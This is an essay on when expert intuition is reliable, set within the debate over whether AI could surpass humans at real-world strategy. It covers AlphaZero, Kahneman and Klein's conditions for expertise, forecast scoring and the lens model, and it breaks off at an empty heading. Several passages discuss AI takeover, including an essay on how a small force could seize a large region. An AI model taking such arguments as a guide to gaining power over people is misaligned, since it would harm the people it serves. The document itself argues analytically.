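# When expert intuition can be trusted, and whether war and politics allow it

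## What is the simulator objection, and why does human strategic skill bear on it?

Skilled intuition is fast judgment that is reliable because the person recognizes a pattern learned from experience, as when a chess master sees a good move at a glance. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded in 2009 that people acquire it only in regular environments, where practice brings quick and clear feedback. War and politics may not meet these conditions. Generals and heads of government often base decisions on long experience, but it isn't obvious that they have learned much from it.

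Historians and political scientists have argued over how good humans are at strategy, and the question now also matters to a dispute about advanced artificial intelligence. Computer programs play chess and Go far better than any person, and some researchers expect later systems to outdo people by a similar margin at planning a war or winning a political struggle. Skeptics answer with the simulator objection, which is that the programs practised in a perfect simulator, an exact copy of the game with fixed rules and a clear reward, so their success is poor evidence about strategy in the real world. One reply is that humans became dominant without any simulator, and the strength of that reply depends on how good humans are at strategy.

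### How AlphaZero learned

The usual example in this dispute is AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. Silver, Hubert and colleagues gave it the rules of chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi but no human games to study, and it began by moving at random (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017).

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. The network takes in a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of how the game will end. The search uses the network to look ahead. Before every move in training, it ran 800 short simulations, each of which followed a line of moves from the current position and used the network to evaluate the position it reached. The more often the search chose a move, the more likely the program was to play it.

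The program played both sides, which is what "self-play" means. At the end of a game the rules settled the result z as −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw or +1 for a win, and the training procedure adjusted the network to make this quantity smaller:

(z − v)² − π · log p

(The full formula adds a small penalty on large network weights.) The first term is large when the network's prediction was far from the actual result. The second trains the network to bring its initial move probabilities, p, closer to π, the probabilities that the search produced after looking ahead. The improved network then guided the search in the next games, so the opponent got stronger at exactly the same rate.

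AlphaZero's chess training took nine hours and 44 million games, which were generated on 5,000 specialized chips. A person who played one game an hour without sleeping would need about 5,000 years to play that many. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours, and once fully trained it played Stockfish 100 times without losing.

*Learning to Play* (2026) puts the number of possible chess positions at about 10⁴⁷ and of shogi positions at 10⁷¹. Since 44 million games cover almost none of either, the network had to generalize. It had exact rules that always correctly determined which position followed from a move, when a game was over and who had won. The program could also go back to any position and try a different move without penalty.

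A simulator lets a program look ahead before a move and also supplies its practice games. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, a later DeepMind system that looks ahead using its own learned model of the game instead of the rules. MuZero still matched AlphaZero at the board games, so a machine can plan well without a perfect simulator. But it learned that model by playing enormous numbers of games under the real rules, with true results at the end.

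MuZero's results on 57 Atari video games are less encouraging for using the method in messier settings. Extra lookahead helped much less than in Go, and the gains levelled off at around 100 simulations per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that this was because the learned model was less accurate. Even the version designed to learn from less experience used 200 million frames per game, more than five weeks of continuous play at normal speed. MuZero therefore narrows the simulator objection but does not remove the need for a faithful environment to practise in.

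### The objection

The skeptics dispute an inference in *AGI Ruin*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky points out that AlphaZero surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of Go after about a day of self-play, and argues that artificial general intelligence will likewise not stop at the human level. The skeptics accept the claim about AlphaZero but deny that it supports the conclusion about general intelligence.

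In Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018), Chelsea Finn, then a doctoral student who worked on robot arms, said that all the celebrated results came from settings "where you can perfectly simulate the world". A robot arm can start learning in simulation, but simulated physics misses the details of touch, so even screwing on a bottle cap takes practice with real bottles. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, stressed that a learned model is only an estimate and can be far less accurate than a true one when the reality is complex. Others had different worries. Noam Brown, who built poker programs, said that most real strategic interactions involve hidden information. A game also gives the program its goal as a number, but nobody has a formula for the goals of a self-driving car, let alone those of a foreign ministry.

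Some of these complaints now look weaker than others. Brown's program Libratus had already beaten four professionals at no-limit Texas hold'em in 2017. The article listed StarCraft II, a war game in which fog hides the enemy, as one that AI still could not win, but DeepMind's AlphaStar reached grandmaster level at it in 2019. Evidently, hidden information and a huge choice of moves are not enough to stop a machine from playing well. The objection now rests on the fact that poker and StarCraft still have exact rules, unlimited replays and an unmistakable winner.

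In Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* (2023), the journalist Timothy B. Lee contrasted war with chess. Chess has perfect information and simple, deterministic rules, he argued, so a faster computer can always look further ahead. Military planners work from incomplete and partly false information, and discover which of their assumptions were wrong once the battle has begun. They can't game out a campaign digitally, so they have to launch it to learn how it will go. In a follow-up, *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, Lee argued that building a simulator of the world wouldn't solve this problem, because an accurate one requires a great deal of real-world data and so can't replace the missing experience. This seems the strongest part of the case.

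One reader of Understanding AI objected that geopolitics differs from a board game only in being more complicated, and that engineers get new skyscrapers right the first time from models alone. Another replied that the rules of real life are unknown, and gave the example that nobody expected Russia to get so bogged down in Ukraine. Engineers can rely on models for skyscrapers because steel and concrete behave the same way every time and there is a long record of how they fail. War probably lacks such regularities.

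### The reply from human success

People had no simulator either, and no Roman general could replay the war against Hannibal 44 million times. Yet humans came to dominate every other large animal, and some groups of humans came to dominate others. *DeepMind's AlphaZero and The Real World* (2018) touches on the same idea when it says that the real world offers a nearly infinite set of actions at every instant, which more computing power alone will not make manageable, yet humans cope. If a brain can learn strategy from a single run through history, the argument goes, a machine might too.

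The closest thing to a detailed historical case is Kokotajlo (2020), an essay for the research group AI Impacts about the Spanish and Portuguese conquerors of the sixteenth century. Hernán Cortés landed in Yucatán in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and set out to conquer the Aztec empire. Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally take over a large region even if its technology and cunning are only somewhat better than its victims' and it starts with very little data about the region. The essay is about how small a conquering force can be, but it also bears on the simulator objection because Cortés had no practice runs.

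It is unclear how much of this was due to strategy. A commenter at Understanding AI credited European conquest in the Americas to weapons and disease, and remarked that Europeans who arrived without their tools would have needed decades to make new ones. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, suggest that humans owe their lead over chimpanzees more to handing down knowledge than to individual intelligence. Counting conquests as evidence of human skill is also a problem, because the losers were human too, and one side can win a war even if neither is skilled.

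A further rejoinder is that humans may not be good at strategy. If so, human history is not an example of strategic skill acquired without a simulator. The whole exchange has eight premises.

The simulator objection:

1. Game-playing systems became superhuman by practising in a perfect simulator, with fixed rules and a clear reward.
2. War and politics have no such simulator, and nobody can build one without a great deal of real-world data.
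3. Neither a machine nor a person can reach a high level of strategic skill without one.

Therefore superhuman game play is little evidence that AI will become superhuman at real-world strategy.

The reply from human success:

4. Humans came to dominate other species, and one another, without a simulator.
5. They did so in large part through strategic skill.

Therefore premise 3 is false.

The rejoinder:

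6. War and politics do not offer the regularity and feedback from which people could learn such skill.
7. Experts, leaders and commanders have a poor record there.
8. That poor record shows a lack of skill, and is not merely the result of hard problems or able opponents.

Therefore premise 5 is false, or at least unsupported, and the reply fails.

Even if the rejoinder succeeds completely, it only removes one counterexample to premise 3. It does not prove the premise, because a machine might still find a way to learn strategy that people have missed. A skeptic could also fall back on the weaker claim that strategic skill is much harder to acquire without a simulator, which a few gifted commanders would not refute.

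### What "good at strategy" could mean

Soldiers distinguish three levels of war. Tactics is fighting an engagement, operations is running a campaign, and strategy is using force or power to reach political ends. In its war against the United States, Japan excelled at the first two early on but failed at the third. At Pearl Harbor in December 1941, Japanese pilots sank or damaged all eight American battleships in port. The campaign that followed took Malaya, the Philippines and the Dutch East Indies in about six months. Japan's strategy was to make the Americans settle for a negotiated peace, but the war ended in Japan's unconditional surrender. Skill at one level is therefore weak evidence of skill at another, and the dispute over AI is mostly about strategy.

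People also treat predicting events, choosing well, and beating an opponent as one ability. In chess they are nearly the same. AlphaZero's estimate v is a prediction, the search turns predictions into choices, and good choices win games. Outside games, people can do one without the others. An analyst may forecast a coup correctly and not know how to respond. A leader may choose well and still fail, because even the best available plan may have only a 70 percent chance of success.

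Win-loss records can mislead about skill because they depend on the strength of the opponent. AlphaZero lost 40 of its 100 games of Go against its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero. That record alone could make it look mediocre, but both programs were far better than any human. Chess avoids this problem with Elo ratings, which are based on many games among many players. Lee gives ratings of 3545 for Stockfish and 2839 for Magnus Carlsen, the top human. Under the standard formula, Stockfish should score about 98 percent of the points in games between them. No such ratings exist for generals, who fight few wars, almost always under different conditions.

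### Scoring a forecast

Prediction is the easiest of the three abilities to measure. One common measure is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. A forecaster is well calibrated if the things she calls 70 percent likely happen 70 percent of the time. Good calibration alone doesn't require much skill, since a person who gives every coin toss a 50 percent chance of heads is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which tosses will land heads.

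The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, also rewards forecasts that commit themselves. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. A 90 percent forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it doesn't. Somebody who always says 50 percent scores 0.25 whatever happens. The first term in AlphaZero's training formula, (z − v)², is the same kind of measure on a different scale, and AlphaZero was scored on it at the end of every game.

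Overconfidence greatly worsens a Brier score. A forecaster who says 90 percent every time and is right 70 percent of the time averages 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. She would get the same score by always saying 50 percent, although she plainly knows something. If she had said 70 percent every time, she would have scored a better 0.21. A bad score can come from ignorance or from knowledge that the forecaster overrates, which matters for reading the work of Philip Tetlock, the psychologist best known for scoring political experts.

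Published scores also use two scales. Brier's original formula adds the squared error for the event happening to the squared error for its not happening, which doubles every score on a yes-or-no question. The 90 percent forecast then scores 0.02 if the event happens and 1.62 if it doesn't, and constant 50 percent forecasts score 0.5. A reported score of 0.25 is therefore much better than constant 50 percent forecasts on Brier's original scale, but only equal to them on the halved scale.

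## When does experience produce intuition worth trusting?

The rejoinder's sixth premise is that people can't learn strategic skill from war and politics. To judge it, we need to know when people learn from experience at all. The best-known answer comes from Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). For much of their careers, Klein had looked for ways to help executives rely on expert intuition, while Kahneman had run experiments in which intuition went wrong. They expected to disagree, but after several years of joint work they found that they mostly agreed.

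### Firefighters and clinicians

Klein's tradition, naturalistic decision making, studies experienced people at work and grew out of research on chess. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that grandmasters quickly saw the most promising moves, while mediocre players often never considered them. William Chase and Herbert Simon later estimated that a master can recognize 50,000 to 100,000 patterns on sight, and that strong players need about a decade of serious play to learn them.

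In the 1980s Klein and two colleagues studied the commanders of fire crews, who have no time to list their options. Commanders usually thought of only one option, not the two that the researchers had guessed they would compare. They recognized the fire as a familiar kind, which brought a plausible action to mind, and then imagined carrying it out in that building. If it seemed to work, they did it. If they saw a flaw, they tried to fix it, and they moved on to another idea only if they couldn't do so easily. Klein called this a recognition-primed decision.

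Researchers have since found the same pattern in other work, including military command, but this finding is about how people decide, not how well they decide. Collins, in *Expertise*, quotes Klein's story of a lieutenant whose crew sprayed water on a kitchen fire, which roared back at them. He felt uneasy without knowing why and ordered everyone out, and then the floor collapsed into a fire below. The story doesn't show how often such hunches are false alarms.

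A study of nurses in neonatal intensive care is better evidence. The nurses could spot infants with life-threatening infections before the blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't explain how. The researchers went through particular cases with them and worked out which signs the nurses had noticed. Some of these signs were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the list, and it became the basis of a training program.

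Kahneman's tradition, known as heuristics and biases, goes back to a 1954 book by the psychologist Paul Meehl. Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared human predictions, mostly by clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas. The predicted outcomes ranged from academic success to violence. The formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had, but were more accurate in almost every case.

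Kahneman read the book in 1955, when he was assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He watched them in field tests, interviewed them, and felt sure he knew how each would do in training and eventually in combat. Statistics from the officer school then showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value. He still felt just as sure about each new candidate, and he named this the illusion of validity.

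The two camps also hold experts to different standards. Naturalistic researchers usually let a profession identify its own experts, whereas Kahneman's side compares experts with the best prediction a formula can make from the same information. A clinician can do better than a novice but still worse than the formula. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, see a danger in relying on reputation or style of reasoning, and define expertise partly by superior, reproducible performance. That standard seems right to me for generals too, since officers may admire a colleague who was merely lucky.

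### Recognition and its two conditions

Both men accept Simon's definition of intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A cue in the situation brings back information from memory, and that information contains the answer. A nurse who senses that an infant is ill is doing the same kind of thing as a child who recognizes a dog.

If intuition is recognition, the environment must contain cues to recognize, even if the expert can't name them. Kahneman and Klein call this condition validity. An environment has high validity if cues that a person could identify have stable relations to later events or to the results of possible actions. A burning building very likely shows some sign before it collapses. But public information about a company is already reflected in its share price, so it does little to help a trader predict where the price will go.

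An environment can be highly valid and still uncertain. A good poker player loses many hands, but good bets reliably improve the chance of winning. Kahneman and Klein put warfare in the same class as poker, and long-term political forecasting in the same class as picking stocks.

The other condition is an adequate opportunity to learn the cues, which means long practice with quick, unequivocal feedback. Either condition can fail on its own. A fire in a skyscraper with damaged heat shielding obeys the same physics as a house fire, but a fire commander who has never seen one has had no chance to learn its signs. A day trader sees thousands of results, each within minutes, but has almost nothing to learn from them.

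Meeting both conditions may not be enough. Baseball scouts had ample opportunity to learn which players would do well, yet they were too impressed by how a player looked. Collins describes an experiment by Ball and colleagues (1991) in which business students played 20 rounds of a game about buying a company and saw the result of each bid at once. In the usual version, the company is worth anything from $0 to $100 to its owner, with every value equally likely, and 50% more to the buyer. Only the owner knows the value, and he accepts any bid at or above it. If he accepts a bid of $60, the company is worth $30 to him on average and $45 to the buyer, who therefore loses $15 on average. Every positive bid loses money on average, so the best bid is zero, but only 5 of the 72 students learned this.

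Collins concludes that the students failed to gain expertise even though the conditions for it were in place, but I'm not sure they were. About a third of the accepted bids in this game make a profit, so the feedback is immediate but ambiguous, and 20 rounds is not prolonged practice. Still, Kahneman and Klein's claim is difficult to refute. They say only that skill will "eventually" develop in people with enough talent, so one can always answer that the students needed more rounds or more talent.

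### Wicked environments

Experience teaches people little in an unpredictable environment, and it teaches them false lessons in what Robin Hogarth calls a wicked environment. His best example is an early twentieth-century physician who often had hunches about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue but didn't wash his hands between patients, so his hunches kept coming true because he was infecting the patients himself.

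The physician had plenty of practice and clear feedback, and typhoid has a regular course and cause. But his own actions produced the evidence he learned from. An unskilled stock picker who kept an honest record for long enough would see roughly average results. The physician's record would have looked excellent, and each new case would have made him more confident and more dangerous.

Hogarth's term "wicked" also covers settings where feedback is missing. An admissions officer never learns how the rejected applicants would have done, so she can't discover whether her favorite criterion is useless. *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015) gives his contrasting example of a "kind" setting, weather forecasting, where forecasters know a lot about how weather develops and receive accurate feedback.

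People can sometimes repair a wicked environment, though they can't make an unpredictable one predictable. If the physician had washed his hands, or had kept track of patients he suspected but never touched, he would have learned the truth fairly quickly.

### Which professions have expertise?

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, reviewed the evidence on many professions. Kahneman and Klein report where each of them fell:

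| Performance of experienced people | Professions |
|---|---|
| Good | Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
| Poor | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
| Good in some tasks and poor in others | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

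Shanteau looked for features of the work that separated the good performers from the poor ones. He identified predictable outcomes, experience and good feedback, the same factors Kahneman and Klein later settled on. He also found that experts do better when the thing they judge doesn't change. A soil sample stays the same while somebody examines it, but most of the poor performers have to predict what other people will do. Shanteau thought this explained why researchers disagreed about experts. Those who studied decisions had mostly looked at fields like clinical psychology, while those who studied thinking had looked at fields like physics.

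Kahneman and Klein call the mixed results in the last row "fractionated expertise", and they think most professions are like this. An auditor may be good with accounts receivable but much worse at noticing signs of fraud. A financial analyst may be able to tell whether a firm will sell its products but not whether its shares are cheap.

Weather forecasters show how large the differences can be. A table of earlier studies in Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, gives the correlation between forecasts and actual weather as 0.96 for temperature, 0.71 to 0.74 for precipitation and 0.43 for hail. (The hail forecasts came from different forecasters, who worked from radar scans, so some of the gap may come from the set-up.)

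For this reason it makes little sense to ask whether a whole profession has expertise. *Expertise of Court Judges* (2010), a chapter co-written by Len Dalgleish, argues that researchers should assess experts task by task. Intelligence analysts, for example, are on Shanteau's poor list, but *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) includes intelligence analysis among the fields where important tasks may meet the two conditions. Both could be right if, as Kahneman suspects, analysts get ample feedback on their short-term judgments but late, sparse and ambiguous feedback on their long-term ones. This becomes a problem when success at short-term judgments makes analysts confident about long-term ones.

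### Why confidence is a poor guide

People can't easily notice where their own skill ends, because skilled and unskilled intuitions feel the same. In both cases, a single answer comes to mind quickly and without effort. In one well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Almost everyone first thinks the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. About half the students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard gave the wrong answer, as did about 90 percent at some less selective universities, although anyone could check it in seconds.

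Another mistake is to answer an easier question than the one asked. When people are told that Julie could read fluently at age four, they guess that her college grades are about as impressive as her early reading. Early reading predicts grades only weakly, so the guess should be much closer to average. Kahneman probably made a similar mistake with the officer candidates, by judging how impressive they looked in the field test and reporting that as a forecast of how they would do in combat.

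Confidence depends largely on how well the evidence fits together, and weak evidence can fit together well. Five reports that all repeat one unreliable informant make a more coherent story than five independent reports that partly conflict. The experts Klein studied seem less prone to overconfidence. Structural engineers and weather forecasters often refuse to judge matters outside their specialty, perhaps because their errors have quick and direct consequences. But people learn this restraint from good feedback, so those who most need it are the least likely to have it. Kahneman and Klein therefore advise judging an intuition by the environment and the person's history of learning in it, rather than by the person's confidence.

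### Why simple formulas beat people

In 2000, Grove and colleagues compared human and formula-based predictions in 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology. The formulas were more accurate in 63 studies, the humans were more accurate in 8, and the other 65 showed no real difference. Kahneman and Klein reject the conclusion that people are inept. None of these studies found clinicians overlooking a strong cue that the formula used. The formulas were often wrong too, and they did better because the cues were weak.

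Weak cues are hard to notice. Suppose a cue correctly predicts a yes-or-no outcome 55 percent of the time, when guessing would be right 50 percent. A person would need to track about 400 cases before the difference clearly stood out from chance. Few people see that many similar cases, and fewer write them down.

People also use weak cues inconsistently and often judge the same case differently on two occasions, whereas a formula always applies the same weights. According to a CogSci Summaries summary of work by Camerer and Johnson, experts pick different pieces of information from case to case and combine them in different ways.

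In 1970, Lewis Goldberg measured how much inconsistency reduces the accuracy of clinicians' judgments. He asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients as psychotic or neurotic from 11 scales of a personality test, and fitted a formula to each clinician's answers. On new cases, the formula was nearly always more accurate than the clinician it was modeled on. The formula used no information that the clinician lacked, so the improvement must have come from removing the inconsistency in the clinician's judgments. Psychologists call replacing a judge with a model of that judge "bootstrapping".

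Formulas also have demanding requirements. Somebody has to know which variables to include, and there must be a reliable measure of the outcome and a body of similar cases. Conditions also can't change so much that the formula becomes obsolete. Banks can meet these requirements for personal loans, where formulas have largely replaced loan officers.

### The lens model

Psychologists use the lens model, which goes back to Egon Brunswik, to separate a person's contribution to accuracy from that of the environment. They take a set of cues, such as Goldberg's 11 test scales, and fit two linear formulas to it. One predicts the actual outcome from the cues and the other predicts the judge's answers. The accuracy of the judge is then

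r_a = G · R_e · R_s + C · √(1 − R_e²) · √(1 − R_s²)

Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, define the terms as follows:

- r_a is achievement, the correlation between the judgments and the outcomes.
- R_e is the predictability of the environment, or how closely a linear formula based on the cues can fit the outcomes.
- R_s is consistency, or how closely a linear formula based on the cues can fit the judge's answers.
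- G is knowledge, the correlation between the predictions of the two formulas. It is 1 if the judge gives the cues the right relative weights.
- C is the correlation between the parts of the outcomes and of the judgments that the two formulas leave unexplained. It is positive if the judge knows something useful that the formulas miss.

Suppose that C is 0 and that a judge has G = 0.8 and R_s = 0.8. In a predictable environment with R_e = 0.9, her accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.58. If R_e is only 0.3, her accuracy is 0.19. The next table also shows what her accuracy would be if she were perfectly consistent, and the accuracy of a formula fitted to the outcomes themselves.

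| Predictability (R_e) | Judge | Judge with perfect consistency | Formula fitted to outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.30 |

The judge has the same knowledge and consistency in both rows, but her record in the second is a third as good. So a poor record alone can't show that she lacks skill.

Perfect consistency improves her accuracy by a quarter in both rows, so the absolute gain is larger where the environment is more predictable. This seems to conflict with Kahneman and Klein's claim that formulas have a large advantage where validity is low, because the example assumes that she is equally consistent in both environments. Outside the laboratory, people seem to be less consistent when the cues are weak. If her consistency were 0.95 in the more predictable environment and 0.6 in the other, perfect consistency would add about 0.04 to her accuracy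 in the first and 0.10 in the second.

R_e depends on which cues the researcher chose and on the use of a linear formula, so it isn't a limit on how accurate anyone can be. A low R_e may mean that events are unpredictable or just that nobody has measured the right things. If a study of burning houses recorded the flames and the smoke but not the heat of the floor, it would make collapses look less predictable than they are. A commander who noticed the heat would have a positive C. When R_e is 0.3, a C of 0.3 raises the judge's accuracy from 0.19 to 0.36, which is better than either formula in the second row. Private knowledge adds most to accuracy where the researcher's formula fits worst.

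### What the measurements show

*Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), a meta-analysis by Natalia Karelaia and Robin Hogarth, combined lens model results from 249 task environments in 86 papers and found fairly high accuracy overall. A 2007 working-paper version used a slightly different sample of 259 environments and nearly 320,000 judgments. In that sample, accuracy averaged 0.55, knowledge 0.81, consistency 0.80 and predictability 0.79. Linear models of the judges would have averaged 0.64 in accuracy.

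Surprisingly, neither knowledge nor consistency depended on predictability across the whole sample. People weighted the cues about as well in noisy environments as in predictable ones, although their accuracy was lower. Low predictability doesn't seem to prevent learning altogether. But most of these were laboratory tasks, often with two or three cues that the experimenter had picked out. In the field studies, consistency rose with predictability (a correlation of 0.52).

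The results on feedback fit Kahneman and Klein's account less well. People improved with practice, but after allowing for other differences, Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence that telling them the outcome of each judgment helped. Information about the task itself, such as how strongly each cue was related to the outcome, did help. One explanation is that a single outcome in a noisy task gives quick but unclear feedback, because a good judgment often turns out badly. If so, the requirement that feedback be unequivocal is much harder to meet than it sounds.

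Experts did no better than novices in this sample. Kaufmann and colleagues, who left out studies in which people got feedback or could learn during the task, found the same. After they corrected for measurement error and similar problems, experts averaged 0.47 and students 0.46. I wouldn't make too much of this, since the experts and students mostly worked on different tasks. Lens model studies also tend to give everyone the same cues, and much of an expert's skill may lie in noticing which cues matter. In tasks with more than three cues, Karelaia and Hogarth found an average accuracy of 0.62 when people had to work out the cues for themselves, against 0.46 when the experimenter supplied them. That fits Klein's account of the nurses quite well.

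*Deliberate Practice and Performance* (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, 2014) combined 88 studies of how performance depends on accumulated practice. If regularity is necessary for skill, practice should matter more in predictable activities, and it did. Differences in practice explained about 24 percent of the variation in performance in highly predictable activities such as running, 12 percent in moderately predictable ones such as fencing, and 4 percent in unpredictable ones such as handling an aviation emergency. For professions the figure was below 1 percent, but it came from only seven results with 321 people.

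This supports the validity condition, though not very directly. Macnamara and colleagues rated an activity as unpredictable if the situation could change while a person was acting and many actions were possible. Neither is quite the same as having weak cues; a pilot in an emergency, for example, may have excellent cues but very little practice with that particular emergency.

Recent papers have mostly applied the account without testing it. *The Patent Lottery* (2026) uses it to explain why we should expect patent examiners to keep disagreeing, since their feedback is delayed and incomplete. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) compares fields from humor to peer review. It finds that the tacit part of people's preferences is smaller where feedback is quick and unambiguous, with a correlation of −0.69. But the researchers classified the fields after seeing the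 results, and a preference that people can put into words isn't necessarily a good one.

Nobody has a general way to measure an environment's validity in advance. Kahneman and Klein concede that validity can be hard to determine, and their conclusion that long-term political forecasting is impossible rests partly on the failure of Tetlock's experts to predict better than newspaper readers. If bad predictions are the main evidence for low validity, low validity can't explain why the predictions were bad. The account works best where there is separate evidence about the environment, as there is for burning buildings and infections.

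### Intuition and analysis

Kahneman and Klein tried to explain when fast, automatic judgments deserve trust. They don't claim that deliberate reasoning needs the same kind of practice. An engineer can calculate whether an unfamiliar bridge will stand, and a forecaster can look up how often coups succeed without having lived through one. Even the fire commanders tested their first idea by imagining what would happen, rather than acting on recognition alone. AlphaZero similarly uses its network to suggest moves and its search to test them.

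Organizations can also add deliberate checks to an expert's judgment. Kahneman and Klein both like Klein's "premortem", in which a team imagines that its plan has already failed disastrously and each member takes two minutes to write down the reasons. They cite research that found people think of more criticisms when told an outcome is certain. The method gives doubters a reason to speak, though more criticisms don't guarantee a better plan.

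Analysis still depends on the environment, because no amount of thought will find a pattern where none exists. A commander can imagine how a fire will spread only because he has learned how fires behave. But careful records and statistics can pick up regularities too weak for anyone to learn by feel, and a theory can apply to cases nobody has met before. If war and politics fail the two conditions, we have good reason to distrust a general's hunches, but that would mean people can't learn strategic skill at all only if records, theory and deliberate planning also fail to make up for the missing practice.

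## Do war and politics offer the conditions for learning?

Kahneman and Klein support the rejoinder's sixth premise less than one might expect. They class warfare and poker as highly valid though uncertain environments, and they put only long-term political forecasts and stock picking near zero validity. If they are right, a general's hunches about a battle may deserve more trust than a pundit's hunches about the next decade.

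They mention warfare in one line of their conclusions, without citing a study or saying which level of war they mean. They compare it with poker only on validity, but poker also easily meets the other condition, the chance to learn. A professional at a casino table sees about 30 hands an hour, so a thousand hours of play brings 30,000 hands, each with a result within minutes. A general may command in five or six battles. Even if warfare is as valid as poker, commanders could learn much less from it.

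### Seven tasks compared

War and politics involve too many kinds of work for a single answer, so the table applies the two conditions to each task separately. The ratings are rough because nobody has measured the validity of most of these tasks.

| Task | Stability of the cues | Repetitions for one person | Time until results | Link between choice and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air combat | High while aircraft and missiles stay the same | Few real fights, hundreds of practice ones | Seconds to minutes | Clear |
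| Small-unit tactics | Fairly high | Dozens in a hard tour, more in training | Minutes to hours | Fairly clear |
| Campaign planning | High for supply and distance, low for the enemy's plan | A few in a career | Weeks to months | Weak |
| Starting a war | Moderate for the other side's forces, low for its resolve | None or one for most leaders | Months to decades | Very weak |
| Crisis bargaining | Low, because both sides bluff | A few | Days to weeks | Weak and often misleading |
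| Election campaigning | High for party loyalty, low for the effect of a slogan | A few for a candidate, dozens for a consultant | Months, with polls on the way | Weak for a whole campaign, clear for a single experiment |
| Long-range political judgment | Close to zero | Few that anyone checks | Years | Very weak |

Air combat is the part of war most like firefighting. A pilot who turns too hard loses speed, and a slow aircraft has fewer ways to escape, whoever is flying it. Small-unit tactics also depend partly on physical facts. A platoon that crosses open ground in view of a machine gun will lose people in any war. But in real combat the fire often comes from somewhere out of sight, and survivors may not know which of their decisions saved them.

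A campaign planner can calculate much of what matters, such as how much fuel a division burns and how many trucks it takes to carry it. That work needs arithmetic more than intuition. Guessing whether the enemy will counterattack or withdraw is harder, and nobody plans enough campaigns to develop an intuition for it. By the time the outcome is known, thousands of other people have made choices that affected it.

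The decision to start a war comes close to failing both conditions. Satellite images can show how many tanks the other side has, but even its own government may not know how long it will be willing to fight. Early results can also mislead. American forces took Baghdad within three weeks of invading Iraq in 2003, and then fought insurgents for most of the next eight years. A leader who decides against a war never finds out how it would have gone, just as Hogarth's admissions officer never learns about the applicants she turned down. The political scientist Richard Betts has argued that even in hindsight it is hard to tell whether a strategy was a good bet.

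Crises end sooner, but people can learn false lessons from them. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet Union agreed after 13 days to remove its missiles from Cuba. President Kennedy's brother had privately promised that American missiles would leave Turkey, and the few officials who knew kept the promise secret for years. Everyone else could easily conclude that firmness alone had made the Soviets back down. They had a fast, clear result and the wrong explanation for it, which makes this a wicked environment in Hogarth's sense.

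People running election campaigns learn more when they ask narrower questions. A candidate wins or loses for many reasons, so the result is weak evidence of whether the advertisements worked. But a campaign can send canvassers to randomly chosen households, then compare their turnout with that of the other households. The political scientists Alan Gerber and Donald Green did this with about 30,000 voters in New Haven in 1998. A conversation at the door raised turnout by about nine percentage points, while calls from a commercial phone bank had no measurable effect. Campaigns had been buying such calls for years without learning this from experience. Forecasting tournaments are meant to provide similar feedback on political judgment by scoring short-range predictions.

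### When the cues change

An enemy in war can manipulate the cues that experts rely on. Chess opponents adapt too, but they can't change how the pieces move. In 1973 Egypt repeatedly moved troops up to the Suez Canal for exercises. Israel called up reserves in May at great expense, and no attack came. Each exercise gave Israel prompt feedback that such movements were harmless. When Egypt held another in October, Israeli intelligence took it for more of the same, but it was cover for an invasion.

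The more an army relies on a cue, the more its enemy gains by faking it. Patterns that depend on physical limits should therefore last longer than patterns that depend on habit. An enemy can fake the radio traffic of a tank division, but a real division needs fuel to move. Experts therefore have a better chance of learning reliable intuitions about tactics and supply than about what another government intends.

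New technology can make experience obsolete. Before small drones became common, an officer could reasonably have learned that vehicles under trees ten kilometers behind the front were fairly safe, but in Ukraine they no longer are. Both sides there also keep changing how they guide their drones to avoid jamming, so a method that works in one season may fail in the next. People can still learn in such conditions, but only if they practise faster than the methods change.

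The aims of a war can also change during the fighting, unlike the aim of the chess games AlphaZero learned from. The United States entered the Korean War in June 1950 to save South Korea. After its successful landing at Inchon in September, it tried to unify the country by force, then returned to its original aim when China intervened. The armistice of 1953 left the border close to where it had started. The war achieved the first aim but not the second, so an officer who wants to learn from it must first decide which aim to judge it by.

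### How many battles would reveal skill?

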